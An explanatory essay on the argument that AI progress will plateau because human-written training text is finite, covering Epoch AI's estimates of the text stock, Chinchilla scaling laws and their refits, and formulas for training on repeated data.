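# Will AI Progress Plateau? Finite Training Data and the Limits of Current Methods

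## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The plateau argument is that progress in artificial intelligence will slow down, or stop short of certain abilities, because the stock of human-made training data is finite and because machine learning methods are getting better without becoming fundamentally different. It mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since developers train them on text that people wrote. Supporters disagree about which reason matters more and how much progress the argument rules out.

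### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, puts a token at about 0.8 of an English word. The function depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

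Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinchilla, a model DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 1.1 trillion words.

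Developers measure pretraining by its loss, the average error of the model's predictions. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token assigned a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, and one assigned 1% has an error of 4.6. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because different tokens can follow the same text. Nardo (2022) gives the example of "tomorrow is", which can be followed by Monday or Tuesday, in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation.

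A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training makes it useful, and much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described the usual procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. The solution then receives a grade, which serves as the training signal for every step. When the grade comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests, the technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

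Test-time compute is computation used after training, while the model answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before giving its answer, or produce several answers and pick one.

Pretraining in particular relies on human text. Reinforcement learning needs problems and ways of checking the answers, and test-time compute needs no training data. A shortage of text therefore affects the three methods to very different degrees. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading companies now rely on each. Sutskever told Patel that developers were by then using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but his source was what people were saying on Twitter.

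### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Past gains came mostly from scaling, that is, from training larger models on more human text with more computation.
2. The stock of useful human text is finite and grows slowly.
3. The substitutes for fresh human text are worse than the real thing.
4. The methods that turn data into ability have not changed in kind.
5. So progress slows down, or stops short of some abilities.

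Steps 2 and 3 together are the data premise. Step 4 is the methods premise.

Few people in the field dispute the first step as an account of the past. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Sutskever said that scaling had brought much of the progress in one period, most visibly between OpenAI's models GPT-1 and GPT-3. Whether scaling will keep producing progress is less settled. The optimistic view is called the scaling hypothesis, but even Gwern (2020), a writer closely associated with it, left the outcome for the 2020s open in *Scaling Hypothesis* as "sigmoid or singularity". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top.

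Villalobos and colleagues give figures for the second step. They found that the datasets used to train notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and estimated that text on the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year. At those rates, demand doubles in under ten months, while supply takes at least seven years. They expected demand to catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032.

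The third step is much less secure. The same study argues that public human text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, but that synthetic data (text that a model writes or rewrites), transfer from other kinds of data and more efficient use of the existing stock might support further progress. It therefore supports step 2 but leaves step 3 open. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives step 3 partial support from controlled experiments, in which training on the same text more than once helped, with diminishing returns.

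The methods premise comes in two versions. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, blames the architecture. He wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next, rather than the raw words a language model predicts. Others think the architecture is adequate and blame the training, which takes far more experience than a person needs. Transformer surveyed both camps, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon, and described doubts about scaling as a hunch. That seems slightly harsh, since the gap between models and human learners has been observed, and only the inference from that gap to a limit on what models can do lacks evidence.

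### Why it takes both

The data premise can be true while the methods premise is false. A new method might learn more from each token, so that a fixed stock of text would go further. Nardo illustrated this with a marathon runner who reaches halfway in an hour and a half with her shoelaces undone. A spectator who learns about the laces should expect a faster second half, because the runner may stop and tie them. Language models use data wastefully, so in Nardo's view there is probably room to improve. A commenter objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, whereas nobody knew how to build the better algorithm, and research programmes can stagnate for a long time. That is a good reason to be uncertain about when a better method will arrive, but it does not restore the plateau argument, which requires that the improvement not come, or come too slowly to matter.

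The reverse is just as possible, because an old method with plenty of data keeps improving, even if only in degree. If usable text were a hundred times more plentiful, developers could repeat the step from GPT-1 to GPT-3 without any new ideas.

The argument can do without the data premise only by claiming that this kind of training cannot produce the missing ability, however much data there is. That claim is far stronger than step 4 and needs its own evidence.

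Much also depends on what "in kind" means. Sutskever told Patel that the turn from pretraining to reinforcement learning was a move from "one type of scaling to a different type of scaling", and that what the companies were doing would eventually peter out. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* describes the same change, but treats pretraining as only one part of the process and takes recent advances in post-training and in techniques applied while a model runs as a sign that progress is far from over. If a sceptic reclassifies every success as the result of a new method, nothing can count against the methods premise, so it helps to fix the list of current methods beforehand. In 2026 that list has to include pretraining on next-token prediction, reinforcement learning on top of it, and long reasoning at test time.

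### Slowdown and qualitative ceiling

Step 5 contains two conclusions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

A slowdown means that each further gain takes more time or money than the last. The evidence against one would be equal gains on a fixed measure that arrive at steady or shrinking intervals and cost no more each time, especially in years when the supply of new human text had stopped growing. Steady timing alone isn't enough, because developers can keep up the pace by multiplying their spending, even as each gain costs more. Rising costs also have to be judged against the measure used. If the measure is loss, scaling laws imply rising costs from the start, since each equal drop takes more computation than the one before, and this was already true in the years of fastest progress. Rising cost per unit of loss is therefore a sign of a plateau only if it rises faster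 than the old trend predicts.

A qualitative ceiling means that current methods cannot produce some abilities at any scale. One system built by current methods can refute this claim for a given ability by clearly doing what a proponent said in advance was impossible, on problems whose answers were not in its training data. Failures are much weaker evidence for a ceiling. A model ten times the size may succeed, so failures support a ceiling only if performance stays flat across a long range of scale while other abilities improve.

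Either conclusion can be true without the other. AI could improve quickly in mathematics and programming yet never acquire some other skill, or progress could get steadily more expensive even if no skill is permanently out of reach.

### Where the argument came from

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had predicted trouble for deep learning for years. In an earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". He made the phrase famous with his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. In the essay, Marcus doubts that the fashionable remedy of gathering more data will work, but his argument does not involve a shortage of data.

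He argued that scale had improved the prediction of words, which he did not regard as comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law in computer chips arguably had. DeepMind and others had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that the benefits of size faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted hybrid systems that join neural networks to symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing of codes that ordinary software uses. His strongest evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

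Marcus wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", which describes a slowdown. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, which describes a ceiling. Some of his examples are now outdated. He listed arithmetic among the things that deep learning struggled with on its own, but by late 2025 Patel called it obvious that models beat the average person at mathematics. The claim about comprehension is harder to judge because Marcus gave no way to measure it.

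The data premise took shape a few weeks after the essay, with DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so developers with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text. A 2020 OpenAI study had favoured the larger model. Its exponents implied that a hundredfold increase in computation called for about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. The Chinchilla team trained more than 400 models and concluded, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, that both should grow in roughly equal proportion, or about tenfold each for the same increase. Text was therefore a much scarcer input than developers had assumed.

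According to Villalobos and colleagues, the writer nostalgebraist argued in a 2022 post, within months of the paper's release, that its results implied high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck. That September, Nardo assumed a cap of 3.2 trillion tokens and calculated that developers would reach it in May 2025 on the existing trend, or in December 2023 if they followed the Chinchilla recipe.

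Sutskever gave the premise its best-known wording in December 2024, while accepting an award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024), because computation keeps growing while the data does not: "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as adding that "now we've run out". In a machine transcript of the talk, posted as *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he instead says at that point that the field has reached peak data and no more is coming, but that the existing stock will still take it quite far. The transcript is more complete, and its version fits the rest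 of the speech better.

Sutskever spent the rest of the speech on what would follow. He named agents, synthetic data and test-time compute as things people were already trying. He also showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in which the line for early humans and their relatives has a different slope from the line for other mammals, and took it as a precedent for finding a new kind of scaling. He expected progress to continue after pretraining as then practised ended. He said the field would "without doubt" work out what to do, and that superintelligence was obviously where it was heading.

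Sutskever went further towards the methods premise in his interview with Patel, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to 25 November. He divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and said that the field was now returning to research with bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that current work would "go some distance and then peter out", though he immediately added that it would continue to improve. He had a stake in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, less than its largest rivals, and was betting on new ideas over scale.

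The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that, three days after the interview, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He was correcting the many readers who had taken the interview as an announcement that scaling was finished.

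## Estimates of how much human text exists and when it runs out

Most claims about the size of Sutskever's "one internet" come from a single study, which Villalobos and colleagues first posted in 2022 and largely rebuilt in 2024. Reviews from 2026 still rely on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, repeats its range of dates for a shortage of human text, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites it for the claim that the shortage could arrive this decade.

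### From web pages to usable tokens

The calculation starts with the number of pages in Google's index, the list of pages that its search engine covers. To estimate this number, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of clean web pages, and searched Google to see how many results it reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but the estimates varied widely from word to word, and the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

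They then multiplied the number of pages by the average bytes of text per page and the number of tokens per byte. This gave 510 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per page, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion for the total. Much of that text is probably menus, notices and other boilerplate, since 1,000 cleaned pages sampled in the same paper averaged about 640 tokens each.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the study's use of Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The estimate also depends on how much of the web is in English. If the share is 20% rather than the 45% found in Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, the total more than doubles.

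Two adjustments turn the raw total into a usable stock. Only 10 to 40% of the text passes quality filtering. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which multiplies what is left by 2 to 5. The low ends of both ranges give about 100 trillion tokens, and the high ends give about 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues give those same limits as a 90% interval in their summary of the paper, with 300 trillion as the central figure. The projection in the paper uses about 400 trillion. At the rate datasets have been growing, they would go from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in only about four months.

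The 400 trillion figure includes good passages several times. If a quarter of the raw text survives filtering, the usable web holds only about 130 trillion distinct tokens.

The quality adjustment has changed more than any other part of the study. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. They estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that repeating data a few times does little harm. These findings raised the estimate of usable text about thirtyfold.

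The 2022 forecast was nevertheless roughly right about how fast datasets would grow. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, so datasets passed the supposed limit roughly on schedule, and they kept growing. The forecast underestimated the supply of usable text, which depends on filtering technique as well as on how much people have written. The 2024 estimate could be wrong for the same reason.

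### From a stock to a date

If datasets grow by a constant factor *g* each year, the time until they match the stock is

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g}$$

where *S* is the usable stock and *D* is the size of today's datasets. With a stock of 400 trillion tokens, datasets of 10 trillion in 2024 and growth of 2.4 times a year, *t* comes to about 4.2 years. Hence the median date of 2028. The published range of 2026 to 2032 is an 80% interval, so its makers allowed a one-in-five chance that the date would fall outside it.

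Half of the projection extrapolates from past dataset sizes, and the other half calculates dataset size from the computation used in training. Assuming six operations per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a developer who spends *C* operations most efficiently needs $\sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens. By this formula, a dataset of 400 trillion tokens corresponds to a training run of about 5×10²⁸ operations.

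More recent figures lead to much the same date. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Reaching 5×10²⁸ operations would take a hundred times the computation. *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's dashboard of industry statistics, shows training computation growing fivefold each year. At that rate, the increase would take about 2.9 years, which again points to 2028. If xAI spent much of Grok 4's computation on reinforcement learning, which needs little fresh text, the real dataset was smaller and the date is later.

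Because training datasets are growing exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of text only slightly changes the date when it would run out. A stock ten times larger would last about 2.6 years longer, and one half as large would run out less than ten months sooner.

The growth rate matters at least as much. Epoch AI also keeps a database of models and their training data, in which language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year instead of 2.4. At that rate, developers would go from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in 2.8 years, reaching 400 trillion in late 2026.

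Developers also have a commercial reason to train on more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. They pay for training once, but they pay to run the model every time it answers, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Training a smaller model on more text than would be optimal for training alone, called overtraining, can therefore lower the total cost. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the Chinchilla ratio.

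With computation held fixed, raising the ratio of training data to parameters by some factor raises the need for data by the square root of that factor. Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes about 2.2 times the text and moves the date when the stock runs out from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the text, and the stock would have run out in 2025. Developers overtrain small models that heavily, and Llama 3 8B comes close to a factor of 100. They rarely do it with their largest models, where the extra training is very expensive.

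### The forecast against disclosed datasets

Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the trend implies about 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best available check because their developers tend to report how much data they used. The figures below are from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training data (trillion tokens) |
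|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |

The largest dataset in the table grew by a factor of exactly 2.4 between April 2024 and April 2025, from 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Some 2025 models used more than the predicted 24 trillion tokens and others used less. The forecast of demand has held up well so far, although one year is a short test, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on less than half the data that Alibaba used for Qwen3. The database ends in August 2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast of 58 trillion for 2026.

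One database entry that doesn't fit the trend is the 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The database does not mark which sizes come from developers and which are estimates, but this one looks like an estimate calculated from the model's training computation. If it were correct, OpenAI would have been about two years ahead of the trend.

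The companies with the strongest models are missing from this comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI. It is unclear from the data on open-weight models whether these companies hold far more text than Alibaba or have shifted their effort elsewhere and need less.

It is also unclear how much of each disclosed dataset is new human text. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens can include synthetic data and repeated passages, in which case it uses fewer than 36 trillion tokens from the stock of human text.

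Even taken at face value, Qwen3's dataset is only 9% of the usable stock of 400 trillion tokens. Yet prominent researchers say that high-quality text has already run out, perhaps partly because they have a smaller pool in mind. Most developers start from Common Crawl, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40% of 100 trillion tokens survives filtering, 10 to 40 trillion remain, and the largest disclosed datasets are already at the top of that range. A developer who relied on Common Crawl would have run out of usable text in 2025, while the rest of Google's index remained unused.

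*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, possibly also because it uses a narrow definition. It puts high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion tokens and describes models as approaching this limit, though several models in the table had passed it by 2025. The figure is close to the 2022 estimate that Villalobos and colleagues have since abandoned, and it would be a mistake to read it as a newer, more pessimistic measurement.

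Demand could also fall below the trend if developers learned to do more with less text. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting good passages. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think as comparable to the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks, but its chart for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%. Selection helps, but on this evidence it doesn't yet make up for everything the larger developers do.

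### Private text, images and video

The estimate of 510 trillion tokens covers only text that a search engine can find. It excludes private messages, email, and most posts on Facebook and Instagram. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by dividing the amount of text on each of a few large platforms by its share of internet traffic. Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens and has 3.6% of traffic, which suggests some 3,000 trillion for the web as a whole. The same method applied to Reddit gives 140 trillion. The estimates vary by a factor of about twenty depending on the platform, so their average of 760 trillion is a rough guide at best.

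They estimated that instant messages contain over 1,000 trillion tokens. That calculation mistakenly converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. The error hardly changes the projected date of the shortage. They estimated that all the private text plus the upper estimate for the indexed web comes to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delays the shortage by a year and a half.

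Developers are unlikely to get even that much. People sent those messages without expecting a company to train on them, and using them would risk lawsuits. The text is also lower in quality on average than web pages, and it belongs to rival companies that have little reason to share it.

Images and video are easier to obtain but harder to count in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues set one image equal to about 30 tokens of text, halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between a low estimate of 3 and the hundreds of tokens that image-processing systems typically use. They treated each second of video as one image. That would make the world's images equal to about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed text roughly quadruples the raw stock and delays the date it runs out by about 1.6 years.

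The video figure could be too low or too high. Multiplying the paper's inputs gives 300 trillion tokens for YouTube alone, three times the total it reports. But most of a video's useful content may be in the speech, which yields at most 4 or 5 tokens a second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that one frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers need better ways to extract useful information from video.

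People can produce new video faster than new text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously, they would capture about a thousand times the web's existing stock of video in a year. The supply of video is therefore not an obstacle, but it is unclear whether a language model would learn much from it.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030, after allowing for repetition, data quality and other media. The bottom of that range is the 2024 paper's estimate of the usable stock. Although Epoch AI is the institute most responsible for the 2028 date, it does not expect running out of text to stop progress. Its *AI in 2030* considers training runs with a thousand times the computation of the largest models at the time of writing, and concludes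 that finding the data may be difficult but that synthetic and multimodal data should make the problem surmountable.

### Blocked, licensed and machine-written pages

AI companies are not necessarily allowed to train on every page they can find. Some publishers have tried to block crawlers, the programs that download pages for AI companies. O'Brien (2024) reported in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* that they often did so after the companies had already taken their text. Wikipedia has placed few restrictions on AI training. Even losing half the usable stock of text would bring forward the date when it runs out by less than ten months. The loss in quality could be worse, because a news organisation with paid editors has more reason to block crawlers than the owner of a page full of advertising.

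Blocking also means companies have to buy text that used to be free. Amazon signed a licence with the New York Times in May 2025, and by mid-2025 Meta was reportedly in talks with news organisations, according to Stanford HAI. Such deals add little to the stock of text, because a newspaper archive is tiny next to a dataset of 36 trillion tokens. The buyers are presumably paying for reliable, current text and for protection from lawsuits.

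Meanwhile, humans are writing a shrinking share of new web pages. Stanford HAI cites research by the firm Graphite which found that from January 2025 more than half of newly published online content was AI-generated; the latest point on its chart is 51.72%. Stanford HAI doesn't explain how Graphite distinguished AI-generated text from human writing. At this scale Graphite presumably used detection software, and an overestimate of two percentage points would be enough to remove the majority. The title of Graphite's study also refers to articles, a narrower category than online content. The figure therefore supports, at most, the claim that about half of new articles are AI-generated.

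Even a large machine-written share of new pages has a limited effect on the forecast, because the indexed web grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues saw no lasting upward trend in Google's index over the previous decade, perhaps because the 2 to 16% of links that stop working each year offset the additions. If the web grew by 10% a year for four years and machines wrote half of the new text, machine-written text would make up about a sixth of the total, or somewhat more if old pages disappeared. Developers also keep copies of earlier crawls, and text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost all human. Machine-written text does hurt the supply of new human writing. This estimate doesn't address whether the machine-written text is useful for training.

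### Paying people to produce data

The simplest response to a shortage of human text is to pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated in a footnote that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If training datasets kept growing at the trend rate, this would postpone the shortage by months.

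Companies have instead paid for small amounts of specialised material. By 2024, technology companies were using data-labelling services to find people with writing skills or expert knowledge, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*. Spending has since grown. In July 2026, Andrew Ho, who was leaving OpenAI after eight months, predicted that AI companies would have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years. He now sells such datasets, so he has a financial interest in the prediction.

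His argument, as reported in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, is that most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing data. One of his examples is complex analysis in bioinformatics, where even a strong recent model succeeds only about 30% of the time. A web ten times larger would probably contain few records of how biologists do this work. This scarcity supports the broad form of the data premise, but it is unrelated to the 2028 date.

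Epoch AI has suggested judging how serious the shortage is by comparing spending on data with spending on computation. When Villalobos and colleagues published their summary in 2024, the leading laboratories spent far more on computation. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Ho's forecast of over $100 billion in data spending across the industry over several years would fall short of a reversal, since Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

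The companies' large and growing budgets for expert data suggest that they think it works. But Ho also points to a limit on what it can replace. Much professional work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a task that a program can grade. A recording of an expert doing the job well shows one good way to do it, but not whether the alternatives would have turned out better or worse.

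## What scaling theory predicts when data stops growing

If the supply of text stopped growing, developers could still build larger models and spend more computation on training them. Scaling laws give an estimate of how much that would help. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, described the loss at the end of pretraining with this formula:

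$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss due to training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

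If *D* can't rise any further, making the model larger shrinks $A/N^{\alpha}$ towards zero but leaves the data term unchanged. The loss therefore can't fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$, however large the model.

### The size of the floor

This floor depends on which constants are used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. They found that the printed constants fit the data badly because the original paper rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 and because its fitting software stopped before finding the best values, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The table gives each set's results for 10 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest datasets in early 2024, and for 400 trillion, the usable stock in Villalobos and colleagues' projection.

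| Constants | *E* | Data term at 10 trillion tokens | Data term at 400 trillion tokens | Floor at 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 1.72 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 1.72 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.0095 | 1.83 |

The refitted constants are more credible. They imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla team did, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

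The refit also predicts that a shortage of text would cause a slowdown that is barely visible at first but severe after about four years. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between parameters and text, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the two terms are about equal. Once the text runs out, a larger model can therefore remove at most about half of the loss above *E*. Spending ten times the computation entirely on a larger model would remove 28% of that loss, compared with 34% if text were unlimited. A hundred times the computation would remove 41% instead of 56%, and a thousand times would remove 47% instead of 71%. If computation grows fivefold each year, those increases take about 1.4, 2.9 and 4.3 years.

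The formula cannot represent repeated text. The data term for the usable stock of roughly 130 trillion distinct tokens is 0.046 with the printed constants and 0.014 with the refitted ones.

### What a small drop in loss is worth

Going from 10 to 400 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.06 with the printed constants and by 0.03 with the refitted ones. The model would then typically give the correct next token a 6% or 3% higher probability, so 50% would become 53% or a little over 51%.

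A small drop in loss can still reflect a large improvement on hard problems, because loss is an average over all tokens and most of them are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and that a better model gives the right answer a probability of 50% instead of 1%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.69, but the average loss falls by only 0.004. A drop of 0.03 could include several advances of that kind, or it could come entirely from better guesses at surnames and phone numbers.

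Test scores don't have to follow the loss either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a measure with a pass mark can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly, and that scores on a multiple-choice test can reach their maximum while the loss is still falling.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a case in which small gains in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes half the time has $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that mistakes are independent. A model would do better than this if it corrected its mistakes, and worse if early mistakes caused later ones. The calculation also starts from accuracy, and the scaling law doesn't predict how much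 a given drop in loss will raise accuracy.

The loss figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the fitted data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and datasets of 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 400 trillion tokens is 800 times their largest dataset. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty grows with distance from the fitted range, and that having to estimate the irreducible loss adds more. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), separate fits, each based on 128 small training runs, agreed well near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied greatly.

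The table above shows the same problem. The two estimates of *E* differ by 0.12, more than any of the data terms. Besiroglu and colleagues could read individual losses off the chart only to within about 0.01, roughly the size of their whole data term at 400 trillion tokens. The formula is good evidence that extra text brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't reliably show how close current models are to the floor. Frontier developers have the large training runs that could settle this, but they disclose little about them.

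### Where the formula breaks down

A developer who runs short of text will probably train on it repeatedly, but the Chinchilla formula was not designed for repeated data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes three ways the formula fails outside single-pass training. First, the predicted loss rises without limit as the amount of data approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.4. Second, the formula predicts that a larger model is always better for a fixed dataset, so it can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. Third, *D* must represent both the number of distinct examples available and the total number the model sees, so the formula can't describe a second pass over the data.

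Their replacement is

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction $h/(1+h)$ keeps the loss between *E* and $L_0$. The quantity *h* is the sum of three terms: $a/N^{\alpha}$ for too small a model, $b/T^{\beta}$ for too little training, and $cN^{\gamma}/D^{\delta}$ for overfitting. *T* is the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and *D* is the number of distinct examples. The remaining letters are fitted constants. When data is plentiful and the model trains on each example once, the formula behaves like Chinchilla's.

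With a fixed stock of text, a larger model reduces $a/N^{\alpha}$ but increases the overfitting term $cN^{\gamma}/D^{\delta}$, so the loss is lowest at some finite model size and rises beyond it, even with unlimited training. A developer can avoid the rise by stopping at that size, but only more distinct data lowers the minimum loss.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of training runs. They fitted it to most of each set and predicted the rest, which were either the runs that used the most compute or those that used the most data. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, and the best competitor's error was usually about 1.5 times as large. One of the two failures was in their own language experiment, on simple children's stories, when they predicted the high-compute runs from the low-compute ones. The formula's typical error there was 0.183 in the logarithm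 of the loss, more than twice the 0.079 of an older formula designed for repeated data.

The four new experiments were also tiny, using about 6×10¹⁸ operations in total, some 80 million times less than Grok 4. The other five sets came from published studies of language models, and only one of those included repeated data. On that one, the formula's typical error in predicting the expensive runs was about 6% of the loss, several times larger than the 0.03 or 0.06 difference in loss between 10 and 400 trillion tokens. The formula is more plausible than Chinchilla's when data is scarce, but it can't yet predict the floor for a frontier model.

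Bryant and Liu also work through an example in which data is expensive instead of finite, the situation Ho expects for professional skills. They hold the total budget fixed and raise the price of data a thousandfold, from that of web text to that of expert-made examples. The optimal number of passes over the data rises from about 3 to 1,250, data's share of spending rises from 12% to 86%, and the loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

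### Equal gains from ever larger inputs

Scaling laws predict poor returns even with unlimited text, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and the data required as the 11th power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the computation of the model before. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern. They cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but each improvement still requires the same multiple of the computation used for the last.

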